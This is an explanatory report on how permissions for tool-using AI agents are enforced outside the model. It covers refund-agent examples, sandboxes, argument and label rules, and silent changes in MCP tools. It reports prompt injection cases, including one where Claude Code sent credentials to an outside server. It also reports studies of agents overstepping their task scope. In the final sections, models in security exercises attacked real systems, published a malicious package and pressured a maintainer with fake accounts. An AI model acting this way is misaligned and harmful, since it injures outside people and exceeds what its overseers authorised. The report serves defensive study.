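A customer writes that a $45 lamp, order A-1041, arrived broken. Order A-1014 belongs to someone else.

| Proposed call | Schema | Policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund("A-1041", "45 dollars") | fails | not reached | Refused: the amount must be a whole number |
| refund("A-1041", 120000) | passes | fails | Refused: $1,200 is over the cap |
| refund("A-1041", 4500) | passes | passes | The customer gets $45 back |
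| refund("A-1014", 4500) | passes | passes | A stranger gets $45 |

The last call is a wrong permission. The model swapped two digits in the order number, and neither check compares that number with the complaint. The schema checks the type of each value but not the consequences of the call, so it accepts both "A-1014" and "A-1041". It wouldn't catch a mistake about units either. If the model took the amount to be in dollars, it could send 45, and the customer would get 45 cents. The policy also causes wrong refusals, since a customer who is owed $250 for a broken chair can't get it from this agent.

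A sandbox uses the operating system or network to limit what a program can reach. The shop's sandbox might allow connections only to its payment company, which would stop the agent from sending the customer list to another server. But every refund request goes to the same permitted address, so the sandbox can't block incorrect refunds while allowing correct ones.

The shop could also have a person approve each refund, but they would notice the error only by opening the complaint, because an approval prompt for a $45 refund on order A-1014 looks ordinary.

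An automatic check needs the shop's records to catch the swapped digits. *trajectory-judge* (2026) simulates a refund desk, and in one of its six scenarios a customer similarly asks for a refund on someone else's order. The simulation holds the records, so it can check in turn whether the order has already been refunded, is non-refundable, is too old or belongs to another customer. A shop that added these checks to its policy would stop the refund on A-1014, but not a refund on the wrong one of the customer's own orders.

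### Why enforcement sits outside the model

The shop could write the limit into the agent's instructions, but the agent may not follow it. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents' own behaviour with an enforced limit. An operator asked for an immediate $1,200 refund when the limit was $500, and the correct response was to refund nothing and refer the request to someone else. An agent whose refund tool had no built-in limit responded correctly in 3 of 60 trials and issued a refund in 54. Two arrangements that divided the work among several agents responded correctly in 57 and 54 trials, but nothing outside the models would have stopped a $1,200 refund. When the platform enforced the limit, it blocked one attempt, and no refund above $500 went through.

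*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) argues that instructions are a weak safeguard because the model that reads untrusted material also has to enforce its own limits. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. If the model follows them, it may also disregard its limits. A check outside the model applies the same rule to a request regardless of why the model made it.

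*How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal security exercise at Anthropic in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. In 24 of 25 repeats, the agent sent secret credentials to an outside server. Defences inside the model look for departures from what the user wants, but this request came from the user. Blocking the connection to the server would have stopped the leak regardless of who made the request.

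*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea behind these limits to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder on protecting information in computer systems. Two of the 1975 paper's principles are least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs, and complete mediation, which requires a check on every access, not just the first.

Millstone and colleagues tested enforcement by software outside the model in 3,621 trials, using four models and imitations of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. The data owner set a maximum level of access, and a separate policy for each agent could only narrow it. The software could block a call or remove protected records from a result before the model received it. In the main comparison, the share of trials in which protected data leaked or a forbidden action went through fell from 57.6%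 to 0.2%.

Agents also completed less of their work with enforcement, 60.9% compared with 79.1% without it, but some of the work done without it had broken the rules. When Millstone and colleagues counted only useful work done safely, enforcement raised completion by 21.8 points. Four answers still contained a protected value that the model had never received and had evidently inferred from permitted data. A check on tool calls can't prevent such inference.

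### Lists of tool names

The simplest policy is a list of permitted tools. The refund agent might need only get_customer, get_order, refund and reply. If all other tools are denied by default, it can't call one that deletes accounts. But if the list contains only tool names, the agent can refund any amount.

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, measured how much such a list achieves and what further rules add. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel and banking tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material they read. Shavit replayed recorded runs of an agent based on a 2024 version of GPT-4o and checked each call against a policy, which a language model had written for that task from the user's request. These are the results on 76 tasks kept aside for testing:

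| Policy | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks blocked | Ordinary tasks blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | none | none |
| Tool names | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tool names and argument rules | 4.3% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| Names, arguments and order of calls | 2.0% | 31.1% | 40.4% |

The list of names accounted for most of the blocked attacks. Argument rules stopped over half of the remaining attacks without blocking more ordinary tasks outright, though they flagged many more for review. Rules about the order of calls helped least relative to the disruption they caused, because agents often do legitimate steps in an order that the policy's writers didn't expect.

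Many of the wrong refusals blocked harmless lookups. When Shavit exempted tools that only read the user's own data, such as a calendar search, the list of names blocked 8.8% of ordinary tasks instead of 16.2%, without letting more attacks succeed. Fetching a web page had to stay under the policy because the request itself can send data out. Exempting it as well raised attack success under the strictest policy from 2.0% to 5.8%.

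A replay can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal. Shavit points out that a live agent might find another route to the harmful action, or a legitimate way to finish a blocked task. The recorded agent is also old. In a small live test with GPT-5.2, the agent followed the planted instructions in none of 20 runs, so there were no successful attacks for a defence to stop. If the runs were independent, that result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. The table therefore shows how the policies compare for an easily misled agent, and probably overstates how many attacks they would stop today.

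### Rules on arguments

The $200 cap is a rule that restricts an argument of a tool call. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written policies into rules of this kind, which ordinary software then applied to every call. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, the central rule allowed payments only to people the user had named or paid before.

No attacks succeeded in 288 runs with the rules, compared with 46.5% without them. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, although that drop could be chance because there were only 16 different tasks. One failure came from a request to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself, where the rule blocked both the attacker's account and the legitimate one.

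In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent made an injected payment to someone the user had paid before. These payments satisfied the rule but were wrong, like the refund to a stranger.

Restrictions reduce an agent's success on ordinary tasks far more in some kinds of work than in others. On AgentDojo's tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service, one rule never took effect because it referred to an argument that the tool didn't have. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 runs before the rule was repaired and in none afterward, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many of those tasks require the agent to act on names or addresses it finds in what it reads, and injected addresses reach it the same way.

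Argument rules can also improve an agent's work. Yu and colleagues tested theirs on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The share of state-changing calls that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the agent more often completed a task in all of several attempts. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) ran all 164 of the benchmark's airline and retail tasks and found that enforcement improved compliance while preserving task success.

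When software refuses a call, it can return a reason that the model can use to correct the call. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer wanted a refund sent to a Mastercard, but the policy required the original payment method, a gift card. The software blocked the call and returned the reason. The agent explained this to the customer, who agreed to use the gift card. The agent then repeated the call with the gift card, and it went through.

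Badly written rules also cause problems, because the enforcing software applies them literally. Yu and colleagues' language model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in. Because this included the two lookup tools that log the user in, no customer could have logged in. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline's draft rules and 13% of the shop's because of structural faults like this.

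Other faults appear only in use. A telecom policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule blocked payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills that should get them. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule against recorded conversations, where it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

A cap on each call also leaves the total unlimited. The shop's policy would allow ten refunds of $200 each, for a total of $2,000. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language that can limit how many times an agent uses a permission. An attempt counts toward the limit even if the tool fails, since the action may have taken effect anyway.

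When a policy limits how many times each permission can be used, widening one permission can block an action that used to work. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the software searches its permissions in that order. The agent can delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up. The remaining permission covers only A, so the software wrongly refuses to delete B. It would also allow a second deletion of A, which may be wrong too. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues built checks that detect whether a new policy would break existing tasks before it takes effect. In 51 test revisions, the checks approved all 21 that kept every existing task working and none of the other 30.

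### Labels and mandatory access control

Argument rules restrict the values an agent can pass to a tool, but where a value came from can matter just as much. Under mandatory access control, an administrator labels data, tools and agents, and fixed rules determine which flows between them are allowed. The agent can't change the labels or make exceptions, so the restriction holds whatever the agent decides.

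In Agenra, a label has a sensitivity level s, a set of categories C and a trust mark t. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

(max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂)

When an agent combines data from two sources, the result gets the higher of their sensitivity levels and all the categories from both, and it is trusted only if both sources are. If a shop's refund agent combines the trusted, public returns policy with an untrusted, confidential email from a customer, the result is confidential and untrusted. A rule that allows only public data to leave the shop would block the agent from posting that result on a website, even if an instruction in the email led the model to try.

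Such rules can easily be too strict. Nearly every refund starts with a customer's message, so a rule that kept untrusted data away from the refund tool would block nearly all of them. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues offer a narrower rule that restricts where one argument comes from. The shop could require the order number to come from its own lookup of the signed-in customer's orders. An identical number copied from an email would fail the check. The rule still depends on the lookup being correct, and the software can enforce only the requirements written into the policy.

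*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that applies labels to whole chains of calls. SEAgent keeps a graph of how information moves between agents, tools and databases, and it allows an action, blocks it or asks the user depending on the path. For example, a guest in a smart home might leave a message telling the agent to open the front door. SEAgent can let the agent read the message at the owner's request but block any path from the message to the door lock.

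No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark. On ordinary tasks, SEAgent matched the success rate of an unprotected agent. An earlier system, IsolateGPT, completed up to 34% fewer tasks that needed several tools. These results rest on the assumptions that the tools are trustworthy and that an agent oversteps only when outside input prompts it to. The second assumption excludes mistakes the model makes on its own, such as swapping two digits in a refund.

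*APPA* (2026) suggests that much of an agent's useful work depends on what it can do after a step is blocked. Its system also tracks labels, and no attacks succeeded against it. Without the system's plans for recovering from a blocked step, one agent still resisted every attack but completed only 35% of the work on a benchmark of long office tasks. With those plans but without the ability to hand part of a task to a separate branch, it completed 56.5%.

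### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code could originally read files freely but needed a person's approval for most commands and changes. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warned that constant requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic later reported that users approved about 93% of requests.

The 2025 design sets two boundaries in advance and lets commands run freely inside them. One limits the files a command can read or change. The other sends all network traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an allowlist. Anthropic says both are necessary. Without the network boundary, a hijacked agent could send private files to an outsider, and without the file boundary, it could alter other parts of the computer to regain network access. The operating system also enforces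 the limits on any programs that a command starts.

Anthropic says the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, which would take a developer from 50 prompts a day to 8. The figure doesn't measure safety, and Anthropic hasn't published how carefully users consider the remaining prompts. It found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works.

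According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is currently off by default. When the user turns it on, commands inside it can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, but can read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords or keys, unless the user blocks access to them. The allowlist of internet addresses starts empty. The first request for a new address normally prompts the user, but in one mode it goes to a classifier instead. If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it unless an administrator has changed that setting.

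The sandbox covers only shell commands, the text instructions an agent gives the operating system. Claude Code's own file tools and any MCP servers run outside it. Separate permission rules govern tools, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code, not the model, enforces them. Claude Code first checks the rules that deny an action, then those that require the user's approval, then those that allow it, and applies the first rule that matches.

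This order matters when rules overlap. Docker's agent software has the same three kinds of rule but checks "allow" before "ask". If a user lists the same command under both, Claude Code asks for approval, while Docker's software runs the command by default. Someone who copied a policy unchanged from Claude Code to Docker's software could therefore lose that approval step.

Anthropic's claims about sandboxing have become more cautious. In 2025 it wrote that sandboxing keeps even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". In its current documentation, it describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary" and warns that the proxy normally doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. In between, an outside researcher showed that files could leave Claude Cowork, a related product, through an address on its allowlist. The proxy checked the destination correctly, but that destination also accepted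 uploads to other people's accounts. Anthropic then changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own credentials. Anthropic also warns that a tool hosted on someone else's server can change after the user has approved it.

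## What happens when a tool no longer matches its description?

Suppose the supplier of the shop's refund tool releases a second version that reads the amount in dollars instead of cents. Nobody edits the tool's definition, so the name, the schema and the words "in cents" stay the same. The shop's cap is still 20,000, but it now permits refunds of up to $20,000.

| Call | Schema | Policy | Version 1 pays | Version 2 pays |
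|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund("A-1041", 4500) | passes | passes | $45 | $4,500 |
| refund("A-1041", 20000) | passes | passes | $200 | $20,000 |
| refund("A-1041", 20001) | passes | fails | nothing | nothing |

The customer with the broken lamp gets $4,500, unless the payment company refuses refunds larger than the original payment. The model followed the description correctly when it converted $45 to cents.

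If the description were corrected, the model would send 45 and this customer would get the right amount. But the correction wouldn't change the cap, which is a separate record, so a confused or hijacked agent could still refund $20,000.

### How tools and descriptions come apart

Ordinary software updates can make a tool stop matching its description. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, give a real example from GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents create code repositories. Versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 both accept a request that contains only a name, but 1.3.0 creates a public repository and 1.4.0 creates a private one. A model that has read the 1.4.0 definition can correctly leave out the privacy setting when it needs a private repository. If the operator goes back to 1.3.0 while the request waits for approval, the same request creates a public repository.

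To test whether this could happen in practice, Kim and Kang gave a commercially hosted model an artificial tool with a default recipient. They changed the default after the model had written its call but before the call had permission to run. In all 12 delayed calls, the tool acted on the new recipient. With GitHub's server, a request that explicitly set the repository to private had the same effect in both versions, so stating important settings explicitly is an easy precaution.

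Some tool descriptions were never accurate. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a tool that was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. Developers may also describe features they only plan to add, or forget to mention that a search tool uploads each query.

A supplier can also change a tool deliberately after users have approved it, which security researchers call a "rug pull". If the tool runs on the supplier's server, the change takes effect without the user installing anything.

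### Change notices and read-only labels

MCP lets a server tell the client, the software that connects an agent to its tools, when those tools change. Under the July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the client opens a long-lived connection and requests notices about the tool list. The server must not send any type of notice the client has not requested. The rules recommend, but do not require, that a server supporting these notices send one when its list changes.

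The same revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires servers to include a hint about how long clients can reuse each tool list. If a server sets this time to one hour, a client without a subscription could work from an outdated definition for most of that hour.

Neither mechanism helps the shop. The supplier's tool list has not changed, so a server that follows the rules perfectly has nothing to announce.

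A tool's definition can also include hints about its behaviour, such as readOnlyHint, which means the tool changes nothing. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints may change things, destroy data and contact outside systems.

In March 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that hints cannot serve as guarantees, because a server can label a tool read-only and "delete your files anyway". They advise using hints for conveniences, such as skipping a confirmation, and relying on sandboxes and network controls for guarantees. They also report that most clients take installing a server as a sign that the user trusts it, and make no further distinction. A user who installs an unfamiliar server may therefore give its labels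 the same weight as those of an employer's own server.

An honest supplier's read-only promise can be wrong too. Kim and Kang tested DBHub, a server that connects agents to databases. In read-only mode, version 0.22.2 let one call change the database in all five runs, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call every time. Both versions gave the model the same relevant tool definition, so comparing definitions would not have revealed which version was safe.

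### How common are mismatches?

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covers all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry as of August 2026. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one, and found that 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network addresses at least once. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same.

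That figure probably overstates the problem, because it counts every rewritten description as a silent change. Of the servers, 36.4% had rewritten theirs, in some cases perhaps just to improve the wording. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

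The census could not have found the dollar error, because the registry does not store tool definitions. Past changes to a server's description also do not predict future ones very well. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed 19,099 servers for 89 days. A reviewer who rechecked the 5% of servers whose descriptions had changed most in the past would have caught only about 10% of those that changed next.

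Surveys of security weaknesses are harder to compare because their results may depend as much on the scanners as on the servers. Kraishan cites a 2025 study by Hasan and colleagues, who found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers. Kraishan's own scanner flagged serious weaknesses in 11.1% of 14,353 servers, but a hand check of a sample found many false positives, which lowered the estimate to about 7.6%. The scanner found no hidden instructions to the model in any tool description, though it would miss disguised ones. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding, perhaps because careless maintenance causes both.

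Shi and colleagues measured mismatch more directly, by comparing descriptions with code. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, and 17,030 of the tools had a usable description. A language model checked each tool twice, once prompted to confirm that the description matched the code and once prompted to look for differences. The researchers used a further prompt to settle disagreements. They flagged 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those with descriptions, and 35% of servers had at least one flagged tool.

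The true rate may be higher. The researchers checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand. Eight of the flags were wrong, and five of the unflagged tools had a real inconsistency. At that rate, the 15,123 unflagged tools would include about 380 missed cases. Correcting for both kinds of error gives about 2,200 tools, or 13%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five misses.

Many of these inconsistencies would not make an action unacceptable. In the most common kind, 35.4% of the total, the tool did less than described, which will often just waste a call. About a quarter of the flagged tools, or about 3% of all tools with descriptions, had undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. These matter more for permissions, because a user may have approved the tool without knowing about them.

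A tool's live behaviour can change even when its version number does not. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 published MCP servers at fixed versions and repeatedly sent their tools the same inputs over eleven weeks. Seven of the 59 tools stopped giving the responses recorded at the start. Three of those changed after the researchers reinstalled the same versions, possibly because the installation fetched newer versions of software the tools depended on. The study covered only 16 servers, so the 12% rate may not hold for the whole registry.

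### Do agents notice?

Much of the research on changing tools tests whether agents can cope with a new interface. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) renames a tool's arguments, adds outdated examples to its description, or places similar tools beside it. The tool's meaning stays fixed, which is the reverse of the dollar error. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) built a wider benchmark for agent skills, with 174 generated changes and 107 real ones. The generated changes include new web addresses, login methods and software versions. The benchmark also has 250 harmless edits to test detectors for false alarms.

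A renamed argument usually causes an error message, which the agent can react to. The second refund tool runs without an error. If it returns "refunded: 4500", the number matches what the model sent, so the model has no reason to suspect a problem. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values from faulty tools far less often than explicit errors.

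Chen and colleagues also gave an agent replacement tools that had the same descriptions as the originals but behaved differently. Bad results from these tools affected 15 of 16 tasks. Adding a check on the tools' behaviour reduced the number to 9. The agent's measured task success was the same with or without the check, so an operator who monitored only task success would have missed the problem.

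### Which checks catch the dollar error?

The shop could try five checks on its refund tool.

| Check | What the shop compares | Result for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version pin | The installed version with the approved one | Keeps version 2 out if the shop runs the tool itself; may miss it if the supplier runs it |
| Schema hash | The tool's definition now and at approval | Passes |
| Reviewed contract | Each call with a record of permitted uses that a person has approved | Passes |
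| Contract test | The result of a known input with the expected result | Fails |
| Observed effect | The money paid with the amount approved | Fails, but only after the first payment |

Pinning a version means refusing to run any other. This is simple and effective for software on the shop's own computers, but all seven tools whose responses changed in the *ProbeID* study were pinned. Pinning also blocks harmless updates. Kim and Kang tested six calls that were waiting when GitHub's server changed version. Three would have had the same effect under the other version, and three would have created a public repository instead of a private one. Strict pinning stopped all six, while approving the whole release let all six through.

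A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of text. The shop checks whether the hash of the tool's definition is the same before and after the update. The supplier did not edit the definition, so the hashes match and the check passes, even though every refund is now 100 times too large. If the supplier had instead corrected a spelling mistake in the description, the hash would have changed and the shop would have blocked a tool that worked correctly.

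A reviewed contract, sometimes called a manifest, covers more than the schema. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) describes contracts that also record a tool's permitted versions, required access rights and declared side effects, among other things. In a set of artificial cases, the system caught all 35 faults, compared with 8 for a schema check alone, and blocked none of the 10 safe cases. Gupta wrote the cases to exercise the system's own checks, so the result shows that the checks work as designed but doesn't measure how many real faults they would catch. Gupta treats a tool whose behaviour changes while its declarations stay the same as a separate problem. For example, the shop's contract could state that amounts are in cents, but the system would have no measurement to check that against.

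A contract test supplies the measurement. The shop creates a test order, TEST-1, for which a fictional customer paid $45. It calls refund("TEST-1", 4500) and then looks up the payment:

- expected: $45.00
- version 1: $45.00, so the test passes
- version 2: $4,500.00, so the test fails

The test has to use an amount other than 0, since 0 cents and 0 dollars are the same. The shop also has to check the payment record, because the tool's reply may be identical in both versions. If the test runs once a day, version 2 could pay out wrong refunds for up to a day before anyone knows.

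*ProbeID* automates this kind of test for tools whose behaviour shows in their responses. When an operator approves a tool, the system stores its responses to a collection of valid inputs. Later it secretly picks some of those inputs at random, sends them again and compares the answers, ignoring details such as timestamps. If a share p of the stored inputs would expose a change, the chance that m random inputs all miss it is roughly

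(1 − p)ᵐ

If each test input has a 10% chance of exposing a change in a tool, 32 inputs will all miss it about 3% of the time. A test that reads the payment record is almost certain to catch the dollar error, since almost any amount exposes it. But if none of the available inputs can expose a change, repeating the test won't help. In a test with 32 inputs, Chen and colleagues wrongly accepted changed tools in 0.6% of checks when at least one stored input could expose the change. For two other tools, no stored input could, and the changed versions passed every time. The method also cannot detect a tool that gives the right answers while secretly copying data elsewhere.

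Comparing declared with observed effects uses real calls instead of test calls. The shop could compare each payment with the approved amount and suspend the tool at the first difference. This would limit the loss to one refund, or a few if several were already under way. If the payment company can hold payments for review, the shop might lose nothing.

Kim and Kang's system tries to predict from a new version's source code what each waiting call would do before it runs, and allows the call only if the result stays within what the user approved. It allowed the three safe calls from the GitHub test and blocked the three unsafe ones. The system relies on hand-written profiles of how each tool's code works. Kim and Kang wrote profiles for four products, and these handled 29 of 32 releases without changes. The system referred the other three to a person. The shop could use this approach only if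 its supplier published the source code.

### When the task has moved on

A tool can pass all these checks and still be the wrong one to use. Suppose the refund agent has refunded the broken lamp and then, to be helpful, reads the customer's old messages and refunds a late delivery that nobody complained about. The tool worked as described, but the task did not call for the second refund.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, studied this behaviour. They define authorization drift as an agent going beyond what its task permits, without an attacker telling it to. They distinguish four types, which could look like this at the shop:

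| Type | What the agent exceeds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The information it may read | Reads the customer's old messages |
| Tool | The tools it may use | Edits the customer's account |
| Scope | The job it was given | Refunds a second order |
| Time | The period it may act in | Schedules weekly checks of the account |

The researchers built 648 tasks in seven areas, such as finance, security and office work. Each task was meant to have a permitted way to finish that took some effort, and a tempting shortcut that went beyond what was permitted. In one task, the agent had to draft a follow-up email and already had the contact details it needed, but some agents also searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Ordinary-looking details in the tools' results tempted the agents, though the results contained no instructions.

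The study covered 13 models and 25,207 runs. Software detected drift by matching the agent's calls against a list of forbidden ones, and a language model judged whether the agent had completed the task. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
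| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Models that completed more tasks generally drifted more. Ministral-3-14B had the highest rate of completing tasks within bounds, although several models completed more tasks overall. Llama-4-Maverick rarely drifted but also rarely finished a task. Reading too much data was the most common type of drift for nearly every model, and it tended to happen in the first half of a run, while scope and time drift came later.

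Drift was usually avoidable, since at least one model finished without drifting in at least one run on 86% of the tasks analysed. It was also consistent among the three models that drifted most. If one of them drifted on a task once, it drifted in about 85% of repeated runs of that task.

Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt agents to overstep, so these rates do not show how often agents do so in ordinary work. They kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs drifted. Half of those trial runs used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which may partly explain why that model has the highest rate. A human reviewer examined 20 of the finished tasks and judged the permitted route workable in only 70% of them. The test did not include the newest models.

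The limits are sometimes debatable because they depend partly on unwritten professional norms. Some employers might want an agent to check a customer's history before it writes an email, but searching a manager's mailbox is harder to defend.

A stricter workflow, in which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B drew up a plan and then carried it out, cut the agent's drift rate from 61% to 8% but did not solve the problem. Among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%, so much of the improvement probably came from the agent getting less done.

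## What happened when agents were told that real systems were simulated?

An agent's instructions describe its surroundings as well as its task, so they are also a prior map. Breaking into a practice server in a closed exercise harms nobody, but sending the same commands to a company's live server may be a crime. Telling an agent that it is in a simulation therefore gives it very broad permission. If the description is false, the agent acts on P(ŝ) instead of P(s), like a drone with a false satellite reading.

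Security testers use such descriptions in capture-the-flag exercises, where an agent has to break into a machine on a practice network and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. In 2026 several organisations found that agents in these exercises had attacked real systems.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environments. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's released products.

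| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 outside machines installed, and got into a security company's live database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its intended target had shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |
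| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside machine and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |

The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs that attacked the same company, which brings the total to seven runs. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 machines belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them.

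In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. In September, it changed its view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluding that the models had shown biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justified the action) and recklessness (a willingness to cause harm to finish a task). Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. However, none of the models pursued a goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

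### What the models noticed

Early on, while trying to register with PyPI, Mythos 5 wrote that the site's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people and not okay. It then decided that the internet was probably simulated. From then on, it mostly treated realistic details as signs of a good simulation. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

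Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognized from the evidence that the system was real. It showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation, and they classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified the results as real after only 1% of its actions. It described them as simulated after 72% and did not address whether they were real after the rest. This is strong evidence that context changed how the model interpreted the results. But the copies had not been given the prompt, so part of the gap may come from its false description of the system as simulated.

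Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. About 180 actions later, the share had dropped to about 15%, and it was near zero by the time the model published the package.

The internal research model took the question more seriously, spending about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It read 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy of the model put the figure at 66%. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

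The two Opus models made a different mistake. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users, but assumed that the site was part of the exercise because it was reachable and its name matched. When asked follow-up questions, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. In its reasoning, the early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, yet it treated nearly every machine it attacked as part of the exercise. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command to abandon it didn't work.

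### Why a model might lean towards "simulated"

It is reasonable for a model to lean somewhat toward believing that its environment is simulated. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that guesses "simulated" when in doubt will usually be right. Suppose 99 of every 100 environments are simulated and the model sees a sign that is 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds of a simulation fall from 99:1 to 99:20, which is still a probability of 83%. After three independent signs of that strength, the odds are 99:8,000, or about 1%. Mythos 5 saw far more than three signs, but they were hardly independent, since a good enough replica would have produced them all.

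Believing that a target is probably simulated doesn't justify attacking it, though, because even a small chance of harming a real company can be too large. At one point Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding anyway, the model lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% at most. If harming a real company is 1,000 times as bad as failing an exercise, the attack is worth the risk only if the target has less than a 0.1% chance of being real. (The factor of 1,000 is invented, but any plausible factor would be large.) In 56% of the cases where the model admitted some risk and Anthropic then challenged it, the model went back to claiming it was certain the target was simulated. It stopped or narrowed its actions in 7%.

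Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model had excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was fake, and the website was in fact fake. Anthropic had also dropped some environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now calls this a mistake. A version trained with more of these environments averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

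### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a separate incident between July 25 and 28. Its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two exercises. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

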